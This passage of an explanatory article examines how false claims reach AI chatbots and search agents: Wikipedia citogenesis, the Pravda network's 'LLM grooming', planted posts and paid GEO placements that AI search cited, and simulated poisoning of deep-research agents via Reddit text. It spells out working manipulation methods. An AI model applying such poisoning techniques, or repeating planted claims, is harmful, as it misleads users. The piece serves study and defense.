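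Formal quality reviews can also miss hoaxes. Editors of the English Wikipedia awarded "good article" status to an article on the Bicholim conflict, a war that never happened. The article kept that status for about five years, until someone exposed the hoax in 2012, according to Kumar and colleagues. Most Wikipedia articles lack this status, so a system that treated it as a sign of reliability would have trusted the hoax more than most articles about real wars.

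### How a false claim acquires real sources

Zhemao's references failed as soon as somebody looked them up. Circular sourcing produces references that pass this check, because the cited source exists and really does make the claim. It usually works like this:

1. Someone adds a false claim to Wikipedia without a source.
2. A journalist or author repeats the claim without saying where it came from.
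3. A Wikipedia editor, who may be entirely honest, cites the resulting article or book as the source.
4. The claim now looks well supported, so more people repeat it, and editors can cite them too.

Randall Munroe called this "citogenesis" in his webcomic *xkcd* in 2011, according to Wikipedia's *List of citogenesis incidents*.

The hoax about Alan MacMasters, an invented Scottish scientist, is well documented. It began when a university lecturer warned students not to rely on Wikipedia and mentioned that a friend had named himself there as the inventor of the toaster. A student called Alex then replaced the friend's name with the name of the student sitting next to him, Alan MacMasters. The dates below come from the BBC's *Alan MacMasters*.

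| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 6, 2012 | Alex edits the toaster article to say that MacMasters invented it in Edinburgh in 1893 |
| Soon afterwards | The *Daily Mirror* lists MacMasters' toaster among Britain's life-changing inventions |
| February 2013 | Alex creates an article about MacMasters, with a photo of himself edited to look Victorian |
| 2018 | The Bank of England includes MacMasters on a list of 989 scientists eligible for the £50 note |
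| July 2022 | Adam, a 15-year-old in Kent, questions the photo on Reddit |
| September 2022 | Wikipedia redirects the article to a page about hoaxes |

Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* puts the first edit in 2011 instead.

*The Scotsman*, the Scottish government's Brand Scotland website and more than a dozen books also repeated the story. A primary school held a day of activities in MacMasters' memory. Alex kept adding false details, including a role in lighting the London Underground. He told the BBC that when the media picked up these details, "I would cite them, and they would become fact."

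Checking the references therefore couldn't expose the hoax, because an editor who followed one to a newspaper would have found the same claim there. The journalists and authors could have stopped it by asking for an older source, but a claim about who invented the toaster probably seemed too trivial to check.

The hoax had lasted ten years but fell apart within days after Adam questioned its photo rather than its sources. He thought the photo looked edited, but didn't yet know that the man was invented too. His post reached Wikipediocracy, a forum that scrutinizes Wikipedia, and editors nominated the article for deletion in less than 24 hours.

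### Why trusted seeds don't help

Link farms and bought links cost money, but Alex got his support free from organizations that didn't know they were helping him. TrustRank would have been little use against this, because its seed set might well include a national newspaper and a government website, and both had endorsed MacMasters. Penalties wouldn't have worked well either, since the newspaper was careless but hadn't colluded with anyone.

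Counting sources is no better, because the newspapers, books and websites all repeated one original, a student's joke. Such a group of reports, called a copy chain, amounts to one source.

Dates are more useful. A man who invented the toaster in 1893 should appear in sources published before February 2012, but MacMasters couldn't, because Alex made him up that month. Wikipedia's public edit history shows when a claim first appeared there, so a reader can look for an older source. The earlier mentions in Kumar and colleagues' study were informative for the same reason. The test doesn't work for news, where true claims have no older sources either. A forger can also put a false date on a web page, so a library copy or an archived version is better evidence.

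Circular sourcing is so hard to detect that Input considered its prevalence practically impossible to know. An invented Aboriginal god called Jar'Edo Wens stayed on Wikipedia for about a decade and appeared as a real god in at least one nonfiction book before an editor noticed in 2015. German media also reported that a Berlin street was nicknamed "Stalin's toilet". The journalist Andreas Kopietz later revealed that he had made the nickname up on Wikipedia. Other hoaxes might still be undiscovered if the hoaxers never confessed and left no clue such as a doctored photo.

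### When a language model joins the loop

Copies of a hoax can stay online after Wikipedia deletes it. Thirteen months after Adam's post, *Toaster* (2023), published in Ubiquity by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading professional society for computer scientists, still credited "Scotsman Alan MacMasters" with inventing the electric toaster in 1893. An AI search service that fetched this page would find a reputable organization supporting the claim and no sign that the original source was gone. If the service fetched several such pages, its model might also count them as separate confirmations.

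A language model can also take the journalist's place in the loop. It could repeat a false claim from Wikipedia in an answer, a website could publish the answer, and an editor could cite the website. An encyclopedia written by a language model could need even fewer people. The model would write an article from web pages, AI search would cite the article, other sites would repeat the answer, and the model would use those sites when it next revised the article. Any of the journalists, authors and editors who handled MacMasters' story could have stopped it, but an automated loop could run without anyone in a position to doubt the photo.

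Proving that such a loop had occurred would take the kind of evidence that exists for the MacMasters toaster hoax: dated copies of the same false claim in the encyclopedia, then in an AI answer, then on an outside page, and finally in the encyclopedia's references. An AI answer that cites an AI-written encyclopedia is only one of these steps. Even so, the answer doesn't corroborate the encyclopedia if both drew on the same web page. To check, a reader would need to see which sources the encyclopedia used and when each claim was added, as Wikipedia's edit history allowed for the toaster hoax.

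## The Pravda network and AI chatbots

Careless journalists spread the toaster hoax, but the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin news sites, publishes copies of its claims itself. It has published more than 15 million articles since June 2023, although hardly anyone seems to visit its sites. In early 2025, two American organizations suggested that the articles were meant for AI chatbots rather than human readers. Later audits confirmed that chatbots sometimes cite the network, but their findings differed on how often chatbots repeat its claims and why.

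### What the network publishes

The French agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network copies all its content from Telegram channels, Russian state media and official websites, often translates it by machine, and publishes it on sites aimed at particular countries, languages or subjects, such as NATO.

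CheckFirst, a Finnish company that tracks the network, published its latest count in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026). By October 28, 2026, the company had collected 15,046,455 articles from 88 sites in 47 languages. The network was still adding about 18,000 articles a day, even though the EU had sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025.

These articles are copied from far fewer originals. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab reports in *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) that in February 2026, more than twenty of the sites ran the same unsupported claim about a phone call between Ukraine's president and Belgium's prime minister.

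The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) gives the clearest evidence that few people read the network. The network's US site published 3,474 articles in 48 hours in January 2025, but had received only 955 visits in all of December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. The median Telegram channel linked to the network had eight followers.

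### The theory that chatbots are the audience

The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, noticed that the sites were hard for people to use because they had no search function and scrolling often failed. But the crawlers that collect text for search engines and AI training could still pick up large numbers of pages repeating the same claims. The project called this suspected tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models, and thought it the most likely of three motives. The others were to saturate the web so that other sites would quote the network, and to make people believe claims by repeating them in several places.

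It also argued from timing, dating the network to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. This is weak evidence because the start date depends partly on which sites count as part of the network. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, dates the network to April 2022, and DFRLab includes sites that were active in 2014.

NewsGuard was more certain about the motive, and considered the strategy confirmed in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). It quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a meeting there that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan's remark shows that a pro-Kremlin propagandist had the idea, but not that TigerWeb built the network to carry it out.

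The network's pages could reach a chatbot through its training data or through live retrieval, when the chatbot searches the web to answer a question. A model trained on the pages may learn their claims, and removing those claims afterwards could require expensive retraining. If the chatbot finds the pages through live retrieval, its developer can block the sites.

### Why two audits disagreed

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Some of those requests included instructions for getting around the chatbots' safeguards.

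*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 yes-or-no questions. Five used claims from NewsGuard's audit, three covered well-known falsehoods, and five covered obscure claims that the researchers had found only in Pravda stories. They asked each chatbot every question eight times, four in Manchester and four in Bern.

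| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | Tested April 22, 2025 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

The audits' results differ much less on links than on falsehoods, and much of the difference on falsehoods probably comes from how each team asked its questions. One of NewsGuard's prompts was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that he did. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had, and requested a yes or no. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious. It did not report separate results for its neutral questions, which would have allowed the fairest comparison.

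A third audit, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), measured the effect of wording more directly. It tested four chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism. The chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. An auditor can therefore double the citation rate by changing the questions, though the audit counted sources rather than false answers.

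The subject of the question matters even more. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) lists the questions behind all 34 answers that linked to the network. Copilot gave 28 of them, all among its 32 answers to four of the questions. None of its 72 answers to the other nine linked to the network. Grok gave the remaining six, all about a staged video of Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump. No chatbot linked to the network when asked about the well-known falsehoods. With different questions and chatbots, the study could therefore have reported a rate of zero or 88%.

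Only four of the 34 answers that linked to the network used the links to support a false claim. Ten presented the network's pages as one side of "conflicting reports", which still gives those pages undeserved credit. Most of the rest called the claim unverified or connected it with disinformation.

Conversely, a false answer doesn't have to come from the network. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the false answers in Alyukov and colleagues' study but never linked to the network. In NewsGuard's audit, about 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to the network. So at least 95 of the false answers had no such link, although two of the ten chatbots didn't cite sources. Some of the false answers may have come from other sites that carried the same claims.

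### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attributed the pattern to data voids, subjects that few reliable pages cover. A chatbot that searches for an obscure claim may find only the pages that make it. They argued that successful grooming would have produced links to the network in answers to many kinds of questions, not just obscure ones. They also thought that a network built to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects instead of copying everything.

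The first argument is good evidence that the network hadn't taken over chatbots' answers in general. The second is less convincing, because data voids explain where the network gets through but don't rule out grooming. A network that copies pro-Kremlin claims in bulk will fill many voids without aiming at any of them, and an invented event usually starts in a void, since reputable journalists have no reason to cover it until somebody debunks it. Google bombs also worked best on obscure phrases, which had little competition, but people still created them deliberately.

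Debunking can fill a void by giving chatbots fact-checks to cite. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its audit, and no chatbot linked to the network on the Truth Social question. In November 2025, the Australian university UTS (2025) described a quick retest of the Truth Social claim and the one about Trump's effigy. ChatGPT and Copilot called both false and linked to fact-checks. The retest was anecdotal, and the developers might also have blocked the network or improved their models.

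### Audits since then

Maristany de las Casas's audit, published in October 2025, covered 300 chatbot answers in five languages about the war in Ukraine. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 18% of the answers, but only two links led to the Pravda network. The questions were about broader subjects than those in the two earlier audits, such as peace talks and refugees, so fewer of them probably fell into data voids.

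In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five models. It tested the models on claims from a different source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the EU has sanctioned. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified the foundation's claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them. An answer from Mistral's model, for example, supported a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power plants and cited the foundation as its source.

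Chatbots were therefore still repeating Russian disinformation in 2026. But the Demos result doesn't show that the Pravda network's millions of copies were the cause, because chatbots could also repeat claims from a single organization.

### What is known about training data

These audits are mainly evidence about live retrieval. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results, so the chatbot almost certainly found the article by searching. NewsGuard also warned that the network could saturate training data, but its audit didn't test this.

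DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use as training data. The archive held only 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024, but roughly 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny fraction of the roughly 2 billion items in each of the archive's regular releases, though it could be a large share of what the archive holds on an obscure claim.

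An archived page doesn't necessarily end up in a model's training data, since developers filter the archive and remove duplicates. DFRLab therefore gave Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B the first sentence of an article to see whether it would continue word for word. The model reproduced almost perfectly a story by the Russian state outlet RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the story at least 17 times in 2023. But DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.

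The researchers couldn't meaningfully test the Pravda network, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. DFRLab nevertheless concluded that propaganda had already compromised training data. The RT result supports that conclusion for one article, but nobody has shown that the Pravda network changed what a model learned. The word-for-word test could also miss such a change, since a model may learn a claim without memorizing the article.

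Developers can remove the network's content before training a model. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the model's developers filtered out the network's domains. Removing duplicates should also work well because the network copies everything, although translations may be harder to match. NewsGuard correctly objected that new domains keep appearing and that the same falsehoods remain available from the original sources, but removing the copies would still stop one claim from looking like dozens of reports.

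### Links from news sites and Wikipedia

Besides what looks like link farming among its own sites, the network has plenty of leakage from real ones.

ISD's *Link by link* (2025) identified 919 outside sites that linked to the network between July 2024 and July 2025. Analysts read one page from each of the 303 English-language sites. Of these pages, 81% treated the network's article as credible and only 3% explained that it came from a Russia-aligned operation. The sites that treated it as credible included *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes*, any of which might be in a search engine's seed set.

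A critical article can also raise the network's rank by linking to it, because link-based ranking counts links whether or not the author approves of the page. Critics can avoid this by adding nofollow to the link, but an outlet that mistakes the network for an ordinary news site has no reason to do so.

Wikipedia also linked to the network. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links on 1,672 pages in 44 languages, almost four-fifths of them in the Russian and Ukrainian editions. Most led to an older site about Crimea, and many were used as sources for biographies or accounts of local politics. DFRLab suspected the links were part of a strategy, but some editors may have just found the site convenient for local news. Wikipedia marks its outside links as nofollow, which asks search engines not to count them toward a site's ranking, but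 if an AI system repeats a Wikipedia claim sourced to the network, the user may see only Wikipedia cited.

### Effect and intent

By early 2025, chatbots were drawing on the network's pages through live retrieval, mostly for obscure claims, and sometimes repeated those claims as fact. It's unclear how much difference the network made, because without its copies a chatbot might have found the originals on RT or Telegram. A developer could test this by asking a chatbot the same questions with and without the network's sites in the search results. The number of people affected is also unknown, because auditors choose their own questions. Alyukov and colleagues suggested that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which would help show how often people ask about such claims.

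None of this settles what TigerWeb intended. The network's size and lack of readers are consistent with grooming, but also with an effort to impress funders. Alyukov and colleagues pointed out that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Someone paid to spread propaganda could present 18,000 articles a day as a success even if neither people nor chatbots read them. Internal documents or testimony from TigerWeb would be much better evidence of its purpose than another chatbot audit.

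## Posts on platforms that AI search already cites

The Pravda network publishes on its own sites, so an AI developer who knows its domains can block them. A claim posted on Reddit or YouTube is harder to block, because AI search cites those sites often and usually for good reason. Such a post exploits leakage, meaning that a stranger's text benefits from the standing in AI search that the platform gained through other people's posts. Nofollow doesn't prevent this, because the post doesn't need a link.

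Two studies from 2026 measured how well this works. Researchers at Fudan University posted articles about things they had made up and checked whether live AI search services cited them. Researchers at Cornell Tech used questions people really ask, such as which antivirus program to buy, but only simulated the planted text.

### Who can post on the sites that AI search cites

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, by Qi Liu, Geng Hong and their colleagues at Fudan, covers ten AI search services, four from the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) and six from the Chinese-language web. In March 2026, the researchers put 120 questions about products, technical documentation, news and opinions to these services. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. The 20 domains that DeepSeek cited most received 20.5% of its citations, compared with 70.8% for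 Wenxin's top 20.

The most-cited domains vary a lot between services. On average, two services' top-20 lists shared only a fifth of the domains that appeared on either. Ownership accounts for some of the difference. Baidu runs Wenxin, and Baidu's own sites received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, 13.7 times their share on the other services. Doubao cited sites belonging to its owner, ByteDance, almost as disproportionately. Sister sites may be easier for these services to crawl, but the result resembles a seed set that wasn't chosen for reliability.

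On average, ordinary users could post on 8.2 of the ten domains each AI search service cited most. The Fudan researchers picked 22 publishing platforms, tried to open three accounts on each, and published up to 20 harmless posts per account. Fifteen of the platforms had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. On 18 platforms, review took minutes or caused no visible delay.

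Reddit was one of the harder platforms to post on. Anyone with an email address can join, but posting may require karma (points earned from other users' votes), and moderators delete many posts. Toutiao, a ByteDance news platform, required proof of at least 1,000 followers.

### What happened to invented topics

In April 2026 the Fudan researchers published 27 articles, one on each of three subjects on each of nine platforms. The subjects were a made-up engineering concept, a made-up keyboard, and the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers. Every article contained invented names and figures, so the researchers could tell when an AI answer drew on it. They then questioned all ten services daily for a week.

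Eight of the ten cited an article about the made-up concept. This is the study's most striking result, but it also came from the easiest case, because the concept was a perfect data void.

The researchers later repeated the test with ten more inventions, including a snack shop, a toy and a theme park. This time they published only three articles on each.

| Topic | Articles | Services that cited one | Answers that cited one | Answers that repeated an invented detail |
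|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 9 | 8 of 10 | about 39% | about 20% |
| Made-up keyboard | 9 | 3 of 10 | about 9% | about 1% |
| Junior programmers | 9 | 3 of 10 | about 5% | about 1% |
| Ten more inventions | 3 each | 0 to 8 of 10, median 5 | 32% | 29% |

The percentages in the first three rows are estimates that assume each topic accounts for a third of the 1,004 answers. The paper also reports that 62.9% of answers about the concept cited an article, but that figure starts counting only once a service has cited one, so it leaves out services that never did.

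The ten-topic test is a better guide to what a manipulator could expect on an obscure subject. Nine of the ten inventions appeared in at least one service's answers, but only one reached eight services. The tenth invention, a scented storage box, appeared in no answers, apparently because the services misread its name. DeepSeek cited none of the ten. However, the answers repeated invented details more often than in the first test, even though each topic had a third as many articles.

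The keyboard result matters more to anyone worried about product recommendations. The questions asked which keyboard to buy, so the invented one had to compete with real ones, and its claims appeared in about one answer in a hundred. The programmer articles also competed with plenty of existing discussion and did no better. Getting claims into answers was far easier when few or no other sources covered the topic.

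After the eleventh day, the researchers deleted all 27 articles from the first test. Doubao kept citing the deleted articles about the concept for the remaining four days of the experiment. As with the forged papers on Google Scholar, deleting a planted post may not end its influence immediately.

### One good host against forty posts

The Fudan researchers also tested how much the choice of platform matters. They chose five little-known travel destinations and wrote two articles about each, with similar structure and length but different details. They posted one on a platform that AI search often cited and the other on a platform it rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited platform showed up first.

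The researchers then kept adding posts on the less favored side. On the most successful of those platforms, it took 20 posts before any service cited one. On a WordPress site they hosted themselves, 40 posts went uncited for a week.

Adding pages to the WordPress site did nothing, as with a link farm under TrustRank. More posts on a favored platform did seem to help, though with diminishing returns. One article on the Chinese portal Sohu received 24 citations across the ten services, two received 61 and twenty received 128. Each count came from a different invented topic, which may explain some of the difference.

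The WordPress result comes from a single destination, and those 40 posts had to compete with an article already on a favored platform. A self-hosted page can succeed elsewhere. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article for a personal website, naming its author the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours. The more obvious explanation is that no other page ranked technology reporters on hot-dog eating, though the journalist's site may already have had some standing with search engines.

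### Paying someone to post

Companies sell this kind of placement as generative engine optimization (GEO), a term that also covers harmless work, such as making a company's own pages easier for AI search to use. The Fudan researchers found 13 providers, with advertised entry prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month.

They then bought the cheapest option from one seller, paying $14 to promote a research technique that didn't exist. Within 28 minutes, the seller had published 13 posts on five platforms. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them, on Sohu, and repeated invented details that hadn't appeared in any answer before the purchase. The purchase proves that the whole chain can work for $14, but it doesn't show how often, because it tested only one seller, one AI service and one topic, which was another void.

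The seller's accounts are the more worrying part, because they weren't new and had previously posted about unrelated commercial subjects. Four of the 13 posts appeared on Toutiao, whose follower requirement would keep out a new account but not someone who pays to use an established one. Zhemao was similarly able to take over a Wikipedia account with years of history.

Chinese state television had shown the same trade to a mass audience. According to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026), an industry insider invented a fitness wristband with impossible specifications and used software to generate more than ten fake articles about it. Within days, two AI models ranked it highly. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reported that regulators and experts issued warnings after the March broadcast. The wristband did much better than Fudan's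 keyboard, but a television program has a strong incentive to choose an example that works.

### Why different searches return the same pages

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that deep-research agents get little protection from running many searches on each question, even though nobody can predict how those searches will be worded. They ran 176 questions through each of three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions fell into 11 groups, each made up of rewordings of one question or a few closely related ones, such as how to cancel an Xfinity internet contract.

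Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from eight platforms that publish user-generated content, mostly Reddit. For every agent, at least 10 of the 11 question groups had a user-generated page that the agent retrieved for two or more of the group's questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 wordings of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners.

Search engines try to match the subject of a question, which stays the same when the question is reworded. A limited number of pages deal with canceling Xfinity, and a long thread in which dozens of customers describe their attempts is relevant to almost any wording. All three agents also got their results from Google, so no other search engine's ranking could add different pages. Google has tended to favor such threads. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) cites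 an analysis from late 2024 in which Reddit appeared for 97.5% of product review queries.

The pattern depends on the subject. Almost no user-generated page recurred for questions about weight-loss supplements, probably because official health sites take the place of forums in those results. The study's design also encouraged overlap, because a language model wrote the rewordings and the researchers chose subjects on which people often ask each other for advice.

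### How often planted text reached the report

Zhang and colleagues put software between each agent and the search engine instead of posting anything on the live web. For each group, they chose the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often. Whenever the agent's own searches returned that page, the software added about 13 words recommending an invented product or service. Otherwise, the agent received unaltered results.

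A search then had to return the altered text, and the report had to cite the page and name the invented product. The study measured these three steps as exposure, citation, and mention.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, all runs | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Citation, all runs | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Mention, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Mention, exposed runs only | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

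The mention rate for all runs is the exposure rate multiplied by the mention rate among exposed runs, shown in the last row. For Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 gives 0.307. The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text, but in its results those figures are the mention rate among exposed runs. Across all reports, 22% to 37% named the invented product.

In this version of the test, the agents saw only the short extract, typically about 25 words, that a search engine shows under each result. That favors the attacker, who in reality can't choose which words of a thread Google displays. The researchers therefore also gave the agents whole Reddit threads, usually around 1,000 words long, with about 130 planted words at the very end, and altered three pages per group instead of one. With the recommendation buried this way, the invented product still appeared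 in 18% to 31% of all reports, and in 30% to 53% of those where the agent had received the altered text.

The manipulation worked better for some subjects than others. When the short extract reached an agent, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. The researchers guessed that the model treated an unknown coin more cautiously.

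The attack was also much less effective with a more varied set of questions. The researchers collected 460 questions from Reddit posts about supplements and other compounds with little evidence behind them, and tried to get Co-STORM to recommend a compound that didn't exist. It did so in 10% of reports. The attack worked less often mainly because the agent came across the planted text in only 21.5% of runs, about a third of the earlier rate. The mention rate among those runs was 46.5%, almost unchanged.

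All these reports came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model now well out of date. A stronger model might give less weight to a product that only one comment mentions. The simulation also assumed that the text would survive moderation and reach Google's index. For commercial agents, the researchers could only count citations. User-generated content made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports but 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's, so their exposure to such an attack may differ greatly.

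Fudan's keyboard articles were new pages that had to rank in search results, and their claims reached about 1% of answers. The Cornell Tech text was added to pages that search already returned for the question, and it reached 22% to 37% of reports. The comparison is rough, given the reservations above and the studies' different models and questions. But a new comment in an old thread benefits from that thread's existing search position for the question, not just from Reddit's general reputation.

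### Trust in a host and trust in a text

A site's reputation reflects many people's posts and the votes and moderation that sorted them, so it is weak evidence about a comment that nobody has yet voted on or checked. Readers on Reddit can see a comment's score, its author's history and any replies disputing it, but much of this is lost when a search engine passes on a 25-word excerpt.

In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Triedman said that language models "export their trust to external content moderation strategies" on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Zhang added that models treat a random Reddit comment and a government website almost the same. When a newspaper rents out part of its site, it at least has an editor who could take responsibility for the page. On Reddit, unpaid volunteers do much of the moderation, and they never agreed to check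 facts for AI companies.

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies selling these products were using the community to influence AI answers, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. People could still discuss peptides in weekly threads, PPC Land reported. Many of the compounds are injectable and have little evidence from human studies, and the moderators were particularly worried about teenagers.

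One moderator described threads that open with a vague question likely to attract many replies, and marketers who then slip brand names into those replies. The accounts often have a long history of unrelated posts. In another case, someone asked for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from an app. Once people had replied, the poster added a link, supposedly because readers kept asking for it. The moderators believed the app's makers had written the thread and used bots for some of the comments.

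The moderators inferred this from patterns in the posts, and nobody has measured whether the posts changed ChatGPT's or Google's answers about peptides. But the motive is plausible, because firms openly sell this service. One firm, RedRover, advertises "an army of agents publishing blog content and reddit posts" to improve its clients' visibility in search engines and AI answers.

Reddit has money at stake too, since OpenAI and Google pay for access to its content. In July 2026 it announced that its automated systems had caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter, and that users' exposure to spam was 20% lower than a year earlier, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). The figures are Reddit's own and don't show how much spam its systems missed. Short recommendations are the hardest to catch. Zhang pointed out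 that a moderator can't forbid people to praise a restaurant just because an AI might read it, and one of the r/biohackers moderators worried about punishing innocent members.

### What blocking and filtering cost

Since Google's spam rule hardly deters people with disposable accounts, AI developers need defenses of their own, and Zhang and colleagues examined three.

The simplest defense is to ignore user-generated content. The researchers blocked the eight platforms in Co-STORM and reran all 176 questions. This removes any text planted there, but the agent didn't search for replacements, so its average number of sources fell from 12.5 to 10.2. They conclude that blocking harms the reports, but the measured harm was tiny. An AI grader's average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and the variety of sources dropped by about 3%. The researchers argue, reasonably, that such a grader mostly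 rewards good writing and may not detect the loss of first-hand experience. That loss would matter for a question about brunch in Detroit, but leaving out anonymous testimonials may well improve an answer about injecting an unapproved compound. Blocking also misses any open forum that isn't on the list.

A developer could instead check each retrieved text before the agent uses it. Having a language model inspect only the user-generated pages would increase model calls by 7% to 11%, and inspecting every page would increase them by 33% to 61%. The researchers calculated these increases but didn't test how many planted texts the model would catch. They also tested three detectors that need less computation and flag text a language model rates as improbable. Such detectors work against attacks that rely on garbled strings of words, but here they separated planted from ordinary text only weakly,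 scoring between 0.62 and 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The planted text was also more predictable than the ordinary text, so a filter that removed improbable passages would tend to discard real people's comments and keep the advertisements.

Rejecting everything that looks machine-written wouldn't solve the problem either. In *Synthetic Sources?*, a detector classified about 16% of the sources cited by four AI search engines as AI-generated. Most of those sources presumably have nothing to do with manipulation, and a person can write a 13-word recommendation without AI.

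The remaining option is to examine the finished report. The researchers compared each manipulated report with a clean one on the same question and found similarity scores of 0.86 to 0.89, where 1 means the same. Clean reports within a group scored lower against one another, at 0.72 to 0.80, but they answered differently worded questions. Two clean reports on the identical question would have been a better baseline. Even then, a test of overall similarity would be unlikely to detect the planted product, which may take up one sentence in a report of some 550 words. In practice, a developer also wouldn't have a clean report to compare with.

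The Fudan researchers suggested other defenses but did not test them. An AI search service could limit how much any one domain contributes to an answer, though this would hurt narrow questions best answered by a single specialist site. It could look for bursts of near-identical posts, like the 13 bought for $14. It could also give less weight to recent user-generated pages, which would have worked against every article in the Fudan experiments. But a new comment on a five-year-old Reddit thread would avoid this penalty unless the service checked the comment's date as well as the page's.

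## Copied reports that language models count as confirmation

The Fudan researchers bought 13 posts for $14, all placed by one seller. An AI agent that fetched several of these posts would find that they agreed, and language models often treat such agreement as stronger evidence than it is.

### Why a copy adds nothing

Suppose the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Suppose also that a report of the claim is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it's false. By Bayes' rule, each independent report then multiplies the odds by 4:

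- one report gives odds of 4 to 9, or 31%
- three independent reports give odds of 64 to 9, or 88%
- one report and two copies of it still give odds of 4 to 9, or 31%

The copies add no evidence because, once somebody had published the original, they would have appeared whether or not the claim was true. A reader who counts them as independent would put the probability that the claim is true at 88%, when the evidence supports only 31%. If ten reports all repeated one original, the same reader would put it above 99.99%.

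Many real reports fall between these cases. Three journalists may interview the same witness, who could be wrong, and each may also make their own mistakes. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives formulas for the value of such reports. If the correlation between the journalists' errors is 0.3, the formulas imply that three agreeing reports multiply the odds in this example by about 9, which gives a probability of 50%.

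### How much news is copied

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured copying in 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019. Software that compared runs of five consecutive words linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of its source archive and so left out many copies.

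They also classified 150 of the linked pairs. News agency stories accounted for 52, and sharing between papers with the same owner for 40. Another 31 were syndicated articles, press releases and similar material. The remaining 27 pairs shared only text such as login pages and weren't copies. Removing such text eliminated most of the errors and left the 18.9% figure unchanged.

Most copying is ordinary business, so a defender can't treat it as a sign of manipulation. The problem arises when a reader counts each copy as separate confirmation, as could happen with the newspapers and books that repeated the toaster hoax.

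### Four judges and invented people

Metales and colleagues then asked four language models to judge 80 false claims about invented people. The models had no prior information about these people, and without a report they accepted almost none of the claims. The researchers next showed them one-sentence reports attributed to invented news outlets.

| Judge | One report | Three copies | Three copies and a note that they share one source | Three different wordings |
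|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
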